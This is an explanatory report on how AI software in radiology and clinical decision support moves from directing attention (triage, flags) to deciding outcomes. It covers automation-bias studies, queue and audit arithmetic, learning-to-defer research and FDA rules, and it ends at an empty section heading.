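# The line between AI that directs attention and AI that decides outcomes

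## What it means to direct attention and to decide

Many rules on artificial intelligence (AI) separate systems that direct a person's attention from systems that decide what happens to someone. Under such rules, software may sort cases, mark some for a closer look or suggest an answer, while a doctor, judge, loan officer or moderator makes the final decision. Medicine, law, finance and content moderation each have their own version of this line. How much the line protects people depends on what the person deciding does with the software's output and what happens to the cases nobody looks at.

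### One X-ray handled in four ways

A patient with a cough gets a chest X-ray. The image joins a worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist to interpret. AI can be used at several points after that, and by 2026 companies were selling or developing a product for each.

Triage means sorting cases by urgency or risk to determine who looks at them, when, and whether anyone does. The most modest triage software changes only the order of the queue. For example, CARE Chest X-Ray Triage looks for signs of a collapsed lung and of pneumomediastinum, which is air in the space between the lungs. *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software for Pneumomediastinum* (Hall, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the program a "breakthrough" designation, a status meant to speed promising devices through review. Under the FDA's definition of this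 product class, the software passes on nothing from its image analysis except the triage result and a notification. The radiologist sees that the X-ray has moved up the queue but gets no mark on the image to show where the problem might be.

A flag is a mark that tells a person to look at a case, or at part of one. For example, DeepHealth has FDA clearance for a program that detects suspected abnormalities on a chest X-ray and shows where they are, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). An alert that a whole X-ray is urgent is also a flag. An unflagged case is one the system did not mark for attention.

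Aidoc, another company in this market, is working on software that would write a preliminary report covering more than 100 possible findings, as Reuter reported in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (2026). Such a draft is a recommendation, a proposed answer or action that a person may accept or reject. The radiologist can sign, rewrite or discard it. The border between a flag and a recommendation is not sharp. Vara, a Berlin maker of mammogram-reading software, distinguishes tools that mark a region without judging how suspicious it is from later tools that also rate the suspicion or name the type of lesion. A circle with a high suspicion score beside it is close to a proposed diagnosis.

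Software can also issue the report. According to Sectra's product page *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, ChestLink analyses chest X-rays of adults and, when it finds nothing abnormal, signs off the report without a radiologist reading the scan. Signing off the report is a determination, the act that fixes the outcome for the person concerned. The patient hears that the X-ray was normal, and nobody has a reason to look again unless the symptoms get worse. When software only reorders, marks or drafts, the radiologist makes the determination.

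ChestLink also directs attention, by putting the remaining X-rays in order of priority and overlaying marks for 75 kinds of finding. Sectra describes its job as answering one question, "does this chest X-ray need a radiologist?" Answering that question is triage, but a "no" is also a decision that the X-ray doesn't need a radiologist.

The default outcome is what happens to a case if no human acts on it. An X-ray far down the queue stays unread, and an unsigned draft stays a draft, but an X-ray that ChestLink has passed as normal is reported as normal. European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. In September 2026, Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist and sends all others to at least one (Constantin, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, 2026). In programmes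 that adopt the software, the default outcome for some women will change from no result to an all-clear.

### Four stages, each with its own level

A model from human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines, helps to classify these products. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions that a machine can take over into four stages. Information acquisition is gathering and filtering the raw data, here taking the image and showing it to someone. Information analysis is combining the data into an assessment, such as "probably a collapsed lung". Decision and action selection is choosing what to do about it, such as ordering a CT scan. Action implementation is carrying out that choice.

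Designers can automate each stage to any level between fully manual and fully automatic, and the levels need not match. Slides from NASA illustrate this with cockpit aids. To help pilots assess the situation, a display with low automation shows all nearby aircraft, while one with high automation shows only the aircraft likely to be the greatest threat. For decisions, an aid with low automation offers options, while one with high automation makes the decision ("climb climb!!") and sometimes carries it out. Weapons research has used a similar split. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task with this split than under full automation.

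On this scale, moving an X-ray up the queue and marking a spot on it both assist acquisition, because they direct the radiologist's attention. Both also require the software to analyse the image. The triage program must compute some measure of suspicion to reorder the queue, but it doesn't show the radiologist the details. Its place on the scale depends on whether it is classified by what it computes or by what it shows the radiologist, and the FDA's product class uses the latter. A proposed diagnosis is information analysis at a high level, and it becomes action selection once the draft includes a next step. Issuing the report automates all four stages at the top level, though only for the X-rays that the software classes as normal.

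A triage system helps with only the early stages of diagnosing a patient, but it carries out every stage of choosing which X-ray the radiologist reads next. It takes in the images, scores them, picks an order and rearranges the list. The order matters little if the radiologist finishes the list by evening, but it matters a good deal if an unflagged X-ray showing a collapsed lung sits at the bottom for two days.

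The degree of automation is how much of a task a system performs, counting both how many stages it covers and how fully it covers them. A system that covers more stages at the same level has the higher degree, but some pairs of systems can't be ranked. Suppose one program hides all but five X-rays from the radiologist and offers no opinion on those five, while another shows every X-ray with three possible diagnoses beside it. The first automates an early stage heavily, and the second automates later stages lightly. A rule based on stage alone would class the first program as safer, which is hard to defend.

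Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging a system by more than the stage it automates. Their main criterion was its effect on human performance, and they also considered the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. They wrote that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Experimenters have since looked for the stage at which people begin to cope badly with automation failures, and they mainly suspect the step from analysis to action selection.

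### How a machine's error becomes a person's error

Sensitivity is the share of true problems that a system flags, and specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it leaves unflagged. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, cite a review of earlier systems in which AI had a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.89 on chest X-rays. At those rates, the software misses 13 of every 100 abnormal X-rays and wrongly flags 11 of every 100 normal ones.

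The effect of these rates in a clinic depends on how common the problem is. If 30 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, the software flags about 26 of them, plus about 107 normal ones, so only one flagged X-ray in five is abnormal. It leaves about 867 unflagged, of which roughly four are abnormal. If a radiologist reads every X-ray with equal care, there is still a fair chance of catching those four. If the software issues the reports on unflagged X-rays, those four patients get a normal result.

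A radiologist who reads everything, but reads less carefully where the software found nothing, falls between these two cases. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, produces two kinds of error. As Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, a person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the system did not point it out. A person makes a commission error by following the system's advice when it is wrong, either without checking other information or in spite of it.

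Bernstein and colleagues produced both omission and commission errors in a study of chest X-rays. Radiologists read 90 images, half of them showing lung cancer, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They did this first unaided and then with results they believed came from real AI programs. The researchers had in fact chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong, labeling four cancers "Normal" and eight cancer-free X-rays "Abnormal". For the four cancers, radiologists failed to recommend follow-up 2.7% of the time unaided and 33.0% of the time with the false label on record, which is the omission error. For the eight cancer-free X-rays, the rate of needless follow-up rose from 51.4% to 86.0%, which is the commission error.

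The analysis covered only five radiologists and a handful of X-rays, so the direction of these effects is better established than their size. The omission example is also a slightly imperfect one, because a printed "Normal" is closer to advice than a triage system leaving a scan where it was without comment.

People can also miss events because an automated aid fails to announce them. Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that announced events needing a response. Those students knew that the aid could fail but their gauges could not. When the aid failed to announce six events, they missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly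 about 89% of the time, compared with 84% for those without it. Automation bias can therefore do real harm even in a system that is worth having, and an average score will not show that harm.

### Three questions to ask of any system

Because the labels overlap, three questions are more useful for classifying a system: who acts last, what happens if nobody acts, and how often the person departs from the system's output. For the X-ray, the answers are as follows.

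| What the software does | Who acts last | If nobody acts | What a departure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the X-ray up the queue | The radiologist | The X-ray stays unread | Reading in another order |
| Marks a spot | The radiologist | The X-ray stays unread | Dismissing the mark, or reporting a finding elsewhere |
| Proposes a diagnosis | The radiologist | The draft stays unsigned | Editing or rejecting the draft |
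| Issues a normal report | The software | The patient gets a normal result | Reopening a closed case |

Most rules focus on who acts last, and the first three rows look the same by that test. The default outcome barely distinguishes them either, because in all three the patient gets no result until a radiologist acts. But a hospital could change that default without changing the software, for example by sending out draft reports after 24 hours unless a radiologist objects. The radiologist could still reject any draft, but if nobody had time to review one on a busy day, the software's recommendation would become the determination.

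The override rate is the share of AI outputs that the human reviewer changes or rejects. It is the only one of the three answers that requires data on what people do. A rate near zero may mean that the system is nearly always right or that the reviewer has stopped checking. A high rate does not prove that oversight is good either. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject the software's output.

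Interpreting an override rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, published in January 2026, had that information for mammograms that AI or a radiologist read first and another radiologist read second. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI, so the radiologists were evidently not simply accepting the AI's opinions. Final accuracy was still lower when AI went first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI had lower specificity at the chosen threshold and gave the radiologists more false alarms to correct.

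### Why lawmakers like the line

The line between directing attention and deciding determines who is responsible for an error. If a radiologist signs the report, a patient whose tumour went unreported knows whose judgment to challenge, and a court has a professional standard to apply. If software issues the report, the hospital, the manufacturer and whoever set the threshold can each blame the others.

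The line also keeps a person answerable for the decision, in the hope that they will take care over it. Evidence for that hope is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in airline-style cockpits and found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but that may only show that careful pilots feel accountable. Keeping a record can even make errors more likely. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists went along with false alarms more often when they believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file (86.0%) than when they believed it would not (80.5%). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI looks less likely to lead to liability.

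People are not always answerable for each individual case. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Vara says its monitoring system meets that requirement, according to MedTech Dive. The system tracks equipment and daily performance at each screening site and can return a site to full reading by radiologists if the figures drift. Humans therefore oversee the site, but no radiologist looks at the mammograms that the software reports as normal.

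Finally, drawing the line can let useful tools reach the market with lighter checks. *From X-Rays to AI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), explains that in the United States, a manufacturer of software that helps with diagnosis should test the software by itself and also carry out a reader study, which measures how doctors perform with it. For triage software, the federal regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* calls for tests of how accurate the algorithm is and how well the triage works, for example whether clinicians get to the prioritised images sooner. Such tests can measure how many abnormal X-rays the software leaves unflagged, but not how carefully a radiologist reads those X-rays afterwards.

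## Models of when sorting cases settles their outcome

Simple arithmetic can show when a system that only sorts cases also settles their outcomes. This depends on how many problems the system misses, how much time its human readers have, and how often a reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

### Problems among the unflagged cases

Suppose a system sorts 10,000 cases, of which 100 contain a problem, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. It flags 90 of the 100 problems and 990 of the 9,900 problem-free cases, or 1,080 cases in all. The other 8,920 go unflagged, and 10 of them contain a problem. One flagged case in 12 has a problem, compared with one unflagged case in 892.

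Now assume that human readers notice 90% of the problems in the cases they read, flagged or not. If they read every case with equal care, they find 90 problems, as many as they would without the system. If they read the unflagged cases later, they still find 90, but nine of them late. If they never read the unflagged cases, they find 81, and the system has settled the outcome of 8,920 cases.

Whether finding 81 problems is a bad result depends on what the office would do without sorting. An office with time for only 1,080 cases would find about 10 problems by picking cases at random, so sorting helps it find about eight times as many. An office that used to read all 10,000 cases would miss nine problems it used to find, but it would read 89% fewer cases.

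In practice, readers and software tend to miss the same cases. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source risk model on 114,229 mammograms that radiologists had already read, then calculated what would have happened if the lowest-scoring scans had gone unread. Leaving 75% of scans unread would have skipped 223 cancers. Radiologists had recalled 141 of those patients (63%) for more tests, compared with 90% of the cancer patients who scored above the cutoff. The radiologists had missed the other 82 cancers, so leaving the scans unread would have meant missing 141 more. Leaving 36% of scans unread would have skipped 49 cancers, 30 of which radiologists had caught.

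Radiologists with fewer scans to read might read them better. If they caught 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in the remaining scans, they would make up for all 30 cancers lost at the lower cutoff, but only 20 of the 141 lost at the higher one. The 30% is hypothetical, and nobody knows the true rate.

Leaving scans unread also spares healthy patients needless recalls, 5,803 at the higher cutoff and 2,444 at the lower. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to weigh these avoided recalls against missed cancers. According to the paper, a simulation like this one assumes that radiologists read the remaining scans as they did before. Sensitivity then cannot rise and specificity cannot fall, so comparing the two rarely shows which arrangement is better. Expected utility combines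 them by giving each outcome a value. For US mammography, Fan and colleagues use an estimate that finding one cancer is worth as much as sparing 162 healthy patients a recall. That estimate rests on the assumption that experienced radiologists already strike the best balance between finding cancers and avoiding needless recalls.

If one missed cancer counts as much as 162 needless recalls, both cutoffs do more harm than good. The 141 missed cancers equal 22,842 needless recalls, and the 30 missed cancers equal 4,860. A much lower cutoff, which left about 10% of scans unread, would miss two cancers and avoid 593 recalls, a small net gain. This calculation leaves out the value of radiologists' time, and saving that time is the main reason to skip scans. Fan and colleagues found no significant improvement in an earlier US simulation that left 19% of scans unread, and they found that utility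 fell in an earlier Norwegian simulation as the software ruled out more patients.

### What an audit of unflagged cases can detect

An organisation that never reads its unflagged cases doesn't know how many problems they contain. It can estimate the number by reading a random sample. If the true share of problems is p, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so an auditor who finds no problems in the sample can say with 95% confidence that the true share is no higher than that.

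A clean sample gives only limited reassurance. In the example, finding no problems in 300 cases shows only that the rate of problems is below 1%, which allows for up to 89 in the unflagged pile. Since the system found 90, its sensitivity could be as low as 50%. The pile actually contains ten problems, yet a sample of 300 would miss all of them 71% of the time. To show that the pile holds no more than ten, the auditor would have to read about 2,700 cases, or 30% of it, and find no problems. The same limits apply when lawyers sample the documents that review software has discarded. The 1% bound also assumes that the auditor notices every problem in the sample.

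When an audit finds problems among the unflagged cases, the auditor has to scale them up. One problem in a sample of 300 suggests about 30 in the whole pile. With 90 problems flagged, that gives a sensitivity of about 75%. Pooling all the checked cases would instead count 90 problems flagged and one missed, for a sensitivity of 99%. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) studies this mistake in algorithms that identify patients with a disease from their health records. It uses simulations to compare such naive estimates with estimates that allow for how the auditor chose the sample. It also tests a two-step audit, in which the auditor first checks a random pilot of 50 to 150 unflagged patients to estimate how often the algorithm misses cases in each risk group, then chooses further records. Reading more records from the groups with the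 most misses can give a more precise estimate for the same effort, provided the auditor weights the groups correctly.

### When reading later becomes not reading

Some rules forbid software from taking cases off the reader's list. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), a triage device "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the agency includes delays in reading other patients' images among the risks. The length of these delays depends mostly on how busy the reader is.

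Take one reader who can finish μ cases an hour, with λ new cases arriving at random each hour. The load, ρ, is λ/μ. The system flags a share p of the cases, and the reader takes those first but always finishes the case in hand. If reading times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution) with the same average for both groups, the average waits are:

Flagged: (ρ/μ) / (1 − pρ)

Unflagged: (ρ/μ) / [(1 − pρ)(1 − ρ)]

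The term ρ/μ is the average time until the reader finishes the current case. Dividing by 1 − pρ accounts for flagged cases ahead in the queue. Unflagged cases must also wait for other unflagged cases and for flagged ones that arrive later and jump ahead, so their formula has a second divisor.

If 8 cases arrive an hour and the reader can handle 10, the average wait without sorting is 24 minutes. If the system flags 10% of cases, flagged cases wait about 5 minutes and unflagged ones about 26. The overall average is still 24 minutes, because sorting redistributes the waiting without reducing it. On these numbers, a case with a problem that the system misses waits only about two minutes longer than it would have without the system. If the reader interrupted other work for each flagged case, the waits would be about half a minute for flagged cases and 27 minutes for unflagged ones.

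At 12 arrivals an hour, the reader can't keep up. Each hour brings 1.2 flagged cases, which still wait less than 7 minutes on average, and 10.8 unflagged ones, of which the reader reaches 8.8. The backlog grows by two unflagged cases an hour. If the rush lasts only a morning, the reader catches up later and the harm is delay. If it continues indefinitely, or a deadline closes the list, nearly one unflagged case in five goes unread. The sorting then determines the outcome of those cases, even though the software and the rules haven't changed.

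Sorting may still be the best option for an overloaded reader. Of the 10,000 cases in the first example, this reader would leave about 1,667 unread. Sorting would reduce the number of problems in those unread cases from about 17 to about two. The objection to letting software choose the unread cases is therefore stronger where an organisation could afford more readers.

FDA staff have built fuller versions of this model. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) let flagged scans interrupt the radiologist and allowed for emergencies and a second reader. They report that with one radiologist, no emergencies and ten minutes per scan, triage saved the average diseased patient about 2 minutes in a quiet clinic (30% load) and about an hour in a busy one (80%). The basic formula for an interrupted queue gives about 3 and 36 minutes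 for the same inputs, so the finding that triage saves more time in a busier clinic is more dependable than the exact figures.

A hospital may also run several triage programs at once. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) modelled a queue of brain scans with software for two conditions, a blocked large artery and subdural bleeding. No software checked for a third urgent condition, subarachnoid bleeding. Patients with the first two conditions waited less, and those with the third waited considerably longer. When the program for subdural bleeding raised more false alarms, some of them moved patients with subarachnoid bleeding forward in the queue.

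In the model, false alarms from a program for a different condition harmed patients with subdural bleeding by delaying their care. When only the artery software was in use, the delay was less than 15 minutes at the setting that worked best for artery patients. With many more false alarms, it was about 50 minutes. Mastrianni and colleagues had no clinical data to confirm the model with several programs, though an earlier version with one program had passed a test against real data. The usual accuracy figures don't capture this harm, because a triage program's sensitivity accounts for the target problems it misses but not for the urgent cases it was never built to find.

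### When review adds errors

In the third model, the system proposes an answer to a yes-or-no question and a person reviews every answer before it takes effect. The system is wrong at rate e. The reviewer corrects a share d of the wrong answers and spoils a share f of the right ones. After review, the error rate is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces errors only if the corrections, ed, outnumber the spoiled answers, (1 − e)f. This requires d/f to exceed (1 − e)/e, a threshold that rises steeply as the system's error rate, e, falls. The table applies the formula to a reviewer who corrects 50% of wrong answers (d) and spoils 2% of right ones (f), so d/f is 25.

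| System's error rate | d/f needed for review to help | Error rate after review | Share of overrides that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 6.8% | 26% |
| 3.8% | 25 | 3.8% | 50% |
| 1% | 99 | 2.5% | 80% |

At a 1% error rate, 10,000 answers include 100 wrong ones. The reviewer corrects 50 of those but spoils 198 of the 9,900 right ones. Approving every answer unread would do better, because the error rate would stay at 1%. About four in five of the reviewer's overrides are mistakes, but no one could tell that from the override rate alone.

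This result depends on strong assumptions, so it doesn't justify dropping review in general. The model assumes that d and f stay the same as the system improves. Automation bias could lower d, since people may check less when errors are rare, while extra information about the case could raise d and lower f. Studies that compare people with AI provide real values of d and f for particular tasks. The model also assumes that there are only two possible answers, so overturning a wrong one always produces the right one. With ten possible diagnoses, a reviewer can replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

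The most doubtful assumption is that all errors are equally bad. Suppose that the system's errors are all missed cancers, the reviewer's are all needless recalls, and one missed cancer is as bad as 162 recalls. At a 1% error rate, review then helps if d/f exceeds about 0.6, down from 99, so almost any attentive reviewer would help. If instead the system's errors are all false alarms and the reviewer's are all missed cancers, the threshold rises above 16,000. A reviewer who can only add recalls is much easier to justify than one who can dismiss the system's warnings.

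Even when a system is very accurate, some review can help if it goes to the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 60 of the 100 wrong answers fall among 500 cases that the system can identify as doubtful. If the same reviewer checks only those 500, about 79 of the 10,000 answers will be wrong, compared with 100 without review and 248 with review of every case.

### Algorithms that choose which cases people see

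Choosing which cases a model should pass to a person is a research problem. In the older approach, rejection learning, the model passes on a case whenever its confidence in its own answer is too low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argued that this ignores how reliable the person is, who may be even worse at the case. They give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. They proposed learning to defer, which trains the model to minimise the errors of the model and the person combined. They proved that rejection learning is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person is equally reliable on every case.

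One version of the method uses two thresholds on the model's score. Cases below the lower threshold get a "no", cases above the upper one get a "yes", and a person decides those in between. The person has the final say on every case they receive, but most cases may never reach them, and for those the model's answer is the default outcome.

Under the ideal rule in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the system should hand a case to a person when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. A model that is 70% likely to be right should keep the case, despite its uncertainty, if the radiologist is only 60% likely to be right. A model that is 95% likely to be right should still hand the case over if the radiologist is 97% likely to be right. Like the reviewer model, this rule treats all errors as equally serious.

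Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, added a limit on human time. A planner chooses which cases to leave entirely to the algorithm, then divides a fixed amount of human effort among the rest. They tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to detect eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors judging every image made errors on about 5.5% of them, and the algorithm alone on about 4%. Dividing the images between them cut the rate to about 3.5%. Doctors were less likely than the algorithm to err on about 5% of the images, and the time they saved allowed more opinions on the images left to them.

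Raghu and colleagues could also pick out 44% of the images on which the algorithm made no errors. They argue that such cases should go to the algorithm even if society regards a machine's error as far worse than a doctor's. The argument is sound if the algorithm's error rate on those cases is zero, but finding no errors on a test set only puts an upper limit on that rate. They got much better results when they sorted images by the true difference between human and algorithm error instead of a predicted one. Their results were therefore limited by how well they could predict who would err on which image, and human error is especially hard to predict.

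A person's accuracy changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which the specificity of 197 radiologists reading mammograms fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system tracks how often the person has recently been right and hands over fewer cases as that person tires. On chest X-rays, it raised a standard measure of accuracy, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.79 to 0.84. However, the radiologist in that test was simulated, and the researchers had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart. In a smaller test using three people's recorded labels for everyday images, accuracy improved clearly for two of them.

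Mou and colleagues also point out that the system learns how reliable the person is only from the cases it hands over, so one that rarely hands any over can't detect when a tired person has recovered. They suggest handing over a case occasionally just to gather this information, so that the system samples the person's work, much like an audit in reverse.

How cases are sorted may also affect a person's error rate. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that three deferral methods all sent people a disproportionate share of the rarer kind of case. When the methods handed over about 10% of all scans in a set of chest X-rays, they handed over 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. To test how a lopsided selection affects people, the researchers asked 226 online participants to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants classified 72%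 of the smooth galaxies correctly when these made up half of the images, but only 62% when they made up nine in ten. Participants who saw mostly galaxies that were not smooth likewise did worse on those.

This is the opposite of the better-known problem in airport and cancer screening, where people miss rare targets. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their answers after a long run of the same one. The participants weren't experts, and their answers had no consequences. The overall difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant; the clear effect was on whichever type of case was more common. Even so, the finding undermines an assumption behind most deferral methods, that a person's error rate on a case stays the same whatever else the system sends. If that rate does change, a hospital can't use its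 radiologists' accuracy on ordinary scans to decide which scans they should see. It would have to measure their accuracy again on the scans the system actually sends them.

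## Medical rules on triage, advice and diagnosis

The US rule for radiology triage software began with a stroke program. In September 2017, the company Viz.ai asked the FDA to classify ContaCT, which analyses CT scans of the brain. As the FDA explained in 2018, the program texts a specialist if it detects a suspected blockage in a large blood vessel. Unless the FDA decides otherwise, US law puts any new type of device in class III, which requires the agency's most demanding form of approval. The FDA moved ContaCT to class II in February 2018 and published a rule for the whole class in 2020. Makers of similar software now need only 510(k) clearance, for which they must show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

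### What triage software may not do

Under the rule, the software may alert clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting, but it may not mark or highlight a place in the image or remove a case from the reading queue. The standard of care "remains the default option for all cases", so a scan that ContaCT doesn't flag should still reach a radiologist in the usual way.

The FDA listed several risks besides delays for other patients. The software might break down or fail to prioritise a scan that shows a problem. Hospitals might use it on the wrong patients or on images from incompatible scanners, and clinicians might treat an alert as a diagnosis. The FDA addresses all of these risks through testing before sale and information on the label. A test of whether clinicians get to the prioritised images sooner doesn't measure how much longer other patients wait, which is the harm Mastrianni and colleagues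 found in their queue model.

Triage products now cover more conditions than ContaCT did. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*, reports the clearance of a program whose nine targets range from a perforated bowel to a fractured tailbone. More targets mean more chances of a false alarm. If each of nine detectors had a specificity of 95% and their errors were independent, they would together flag 37% of normal scans. In the earlier example of a reader who can finish ten cases an hour and receives eight, raising the flagged share from 10% to 37% would increase the average wait for an unflagged case from 26 minutes to 34.

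### Marks and diagnoses

The FDA set up a different class for software that marks a spot on the image in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020). Another class covers software that helps a radiologist judge how suspicious a lesion is. Under the regulation in eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the clinical user makes the decisions about diagnosis and treatment. A fourth class covers software that both finds and assesses lesions. Innolitics' *QDQ · Radiological Computer Assisted Detection/Diagnosis Software For Lesions Suspicious For Cancer* lists 39 cleared devices under one of that class's product codes, many of them for reading mammograms.

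| Class | What the radiologist gets | What stays outside the software's role | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | A notice that a scan is urgent | Marking a location, removing a case from the queue | Effective triage |
| Marking | Marks on parts of the image | Triage, recommending a diagnosis, replacing the radiologist's review | Readers perform better with it |
| Diagnosis | Information about a suspicious lesion | Deciding on diagnosis or treatment | Readers perform better with it |
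| Combined | The location and nature of a finding | Replacing the clinician's full review or judgment | Readers detect or diagnose better with it |

The tests for the last three classes measure what happens when a person uses the software. But people can do better on average with the software and still do worse on the cases where it is wrong, as the students in Skitka's flight simulation did.

When the FDA created the marking class, a commenter asked it to require data from clinical use after sale. The FDA declined, partly because it had received no reports of problems with these devices in ten years. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because if the software leaves a cancer unmarked and the radiologist misses it too, nobody has an obvious reason to file one.

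The FDA made a similar point in 2026. Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company, had asked it to let manufacturers skip premarket review for software in all four classes under certain conditions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the agency received the petition in October 2025 and rejected it in a letter of April 1, 2026. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made a program less safe. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA replied that doctors may not learn a patient's true condition until a wrong output has already led to a misdiagnosis. With a suspicious mammogram, for instance, a doctor often needs a biopsy to learn whether the software was right.

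The FDA also refused to treat marking and diagnosis as interchangeable, because a test of whether software finds lesions doesn't establish whether it can judge them. It had practical reasons, too, for keeping its own review. Carey reports that, over several years, the FDA put every application under one product code on hold before clearing it, in each case partly because the performance tests or their results were deficient. Many of the manufacturers that applied already had a similar product on the market.

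### Advice that needs no FDA review

Some medical software avoids device regulation entirely. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
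3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on January 6 and reissued on January 29, explains how the agency reads these criteria. In the X-ray example, triage, marks and draft reports all require software to analyse an image, so under the image criterion that software remains a device, however much the radiologist decides. A program that works from the radiologist's written findings can propose a diagnosis without FDA review if it does not also analyse the image and meets the other conditions. Software that advises patients directly is not exempt.

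The criterion on recommendations caused more dispute. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA held that software offering one specific answer, instead of a list of options, was a device. It still holds that a specific diagnostic or treatment output fails the criterion. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

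Such software is still legally a device, and the FDA could resume enforcing the requirements. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency did not define "clinically appropriate". According to an article in the National Law Review, the FDA also has not explained how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. Somebody has to rule out the alternatives before the software can show a single answer, and if the developer or the software does this, part of the choice has been made before the doctor looks at the screen.

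### Urgency and automation bias

For the fourth criterion, the FDA asks whether a doctor could realistically check the advice. In one example, a program that ranks cancer drugs can qualify if it shows the doctor how the developer selected the studies, provides the full reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. In another, a program that ranks depression treatments without those reports or matches remains a device. The test concerns what the software makes available, so an exempt program does not become a device if a doctor accepts the top item every time without opening any of the studies.

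The FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and test results may escape enforcement, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours may not. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA doesn't say where the boundary lies between the two.

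This exclusion can reverse the usual ranking, in which software that gives advice is regulated more strictly than software that directs attention. Software that detects possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and sounds an alarm is a device, even if the alarm only brings a doctor to the bedside. Software that recommends an antibiotic for a patient who is not in immediate danger may need no review. In this part of the rules, the time available to question an output matters more than whether the output is a flag or a recommendation. The FDA does exempt some simple flags, such as a warning about low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin.

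The FDA considers time because of automation bias, which it says involves errors of both commission and omission and increases in urgent situations. In 2022, the agency discussed this bias under the criterion on recommendations, which concerns what the software offers. In 2026, it moved the discussion to the criterion on independent review, which concerns whether the doctor can form a separate judgment. It now considers both the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when applying that criterion.

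In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley objects that the FDA still cites only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute as evidence for this policy, and that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work. The first objection is fair, but newer medical evidence also shows automation bias. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, false AI results led radiologists to miss cancers they had caught unaided. The experiment was a reading test, not an emergency, which suggests a different weakness in the policy. Excluding urgent decisions won't remove automation bias from non-urgent ones.

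### How much the 2026 guidance changed

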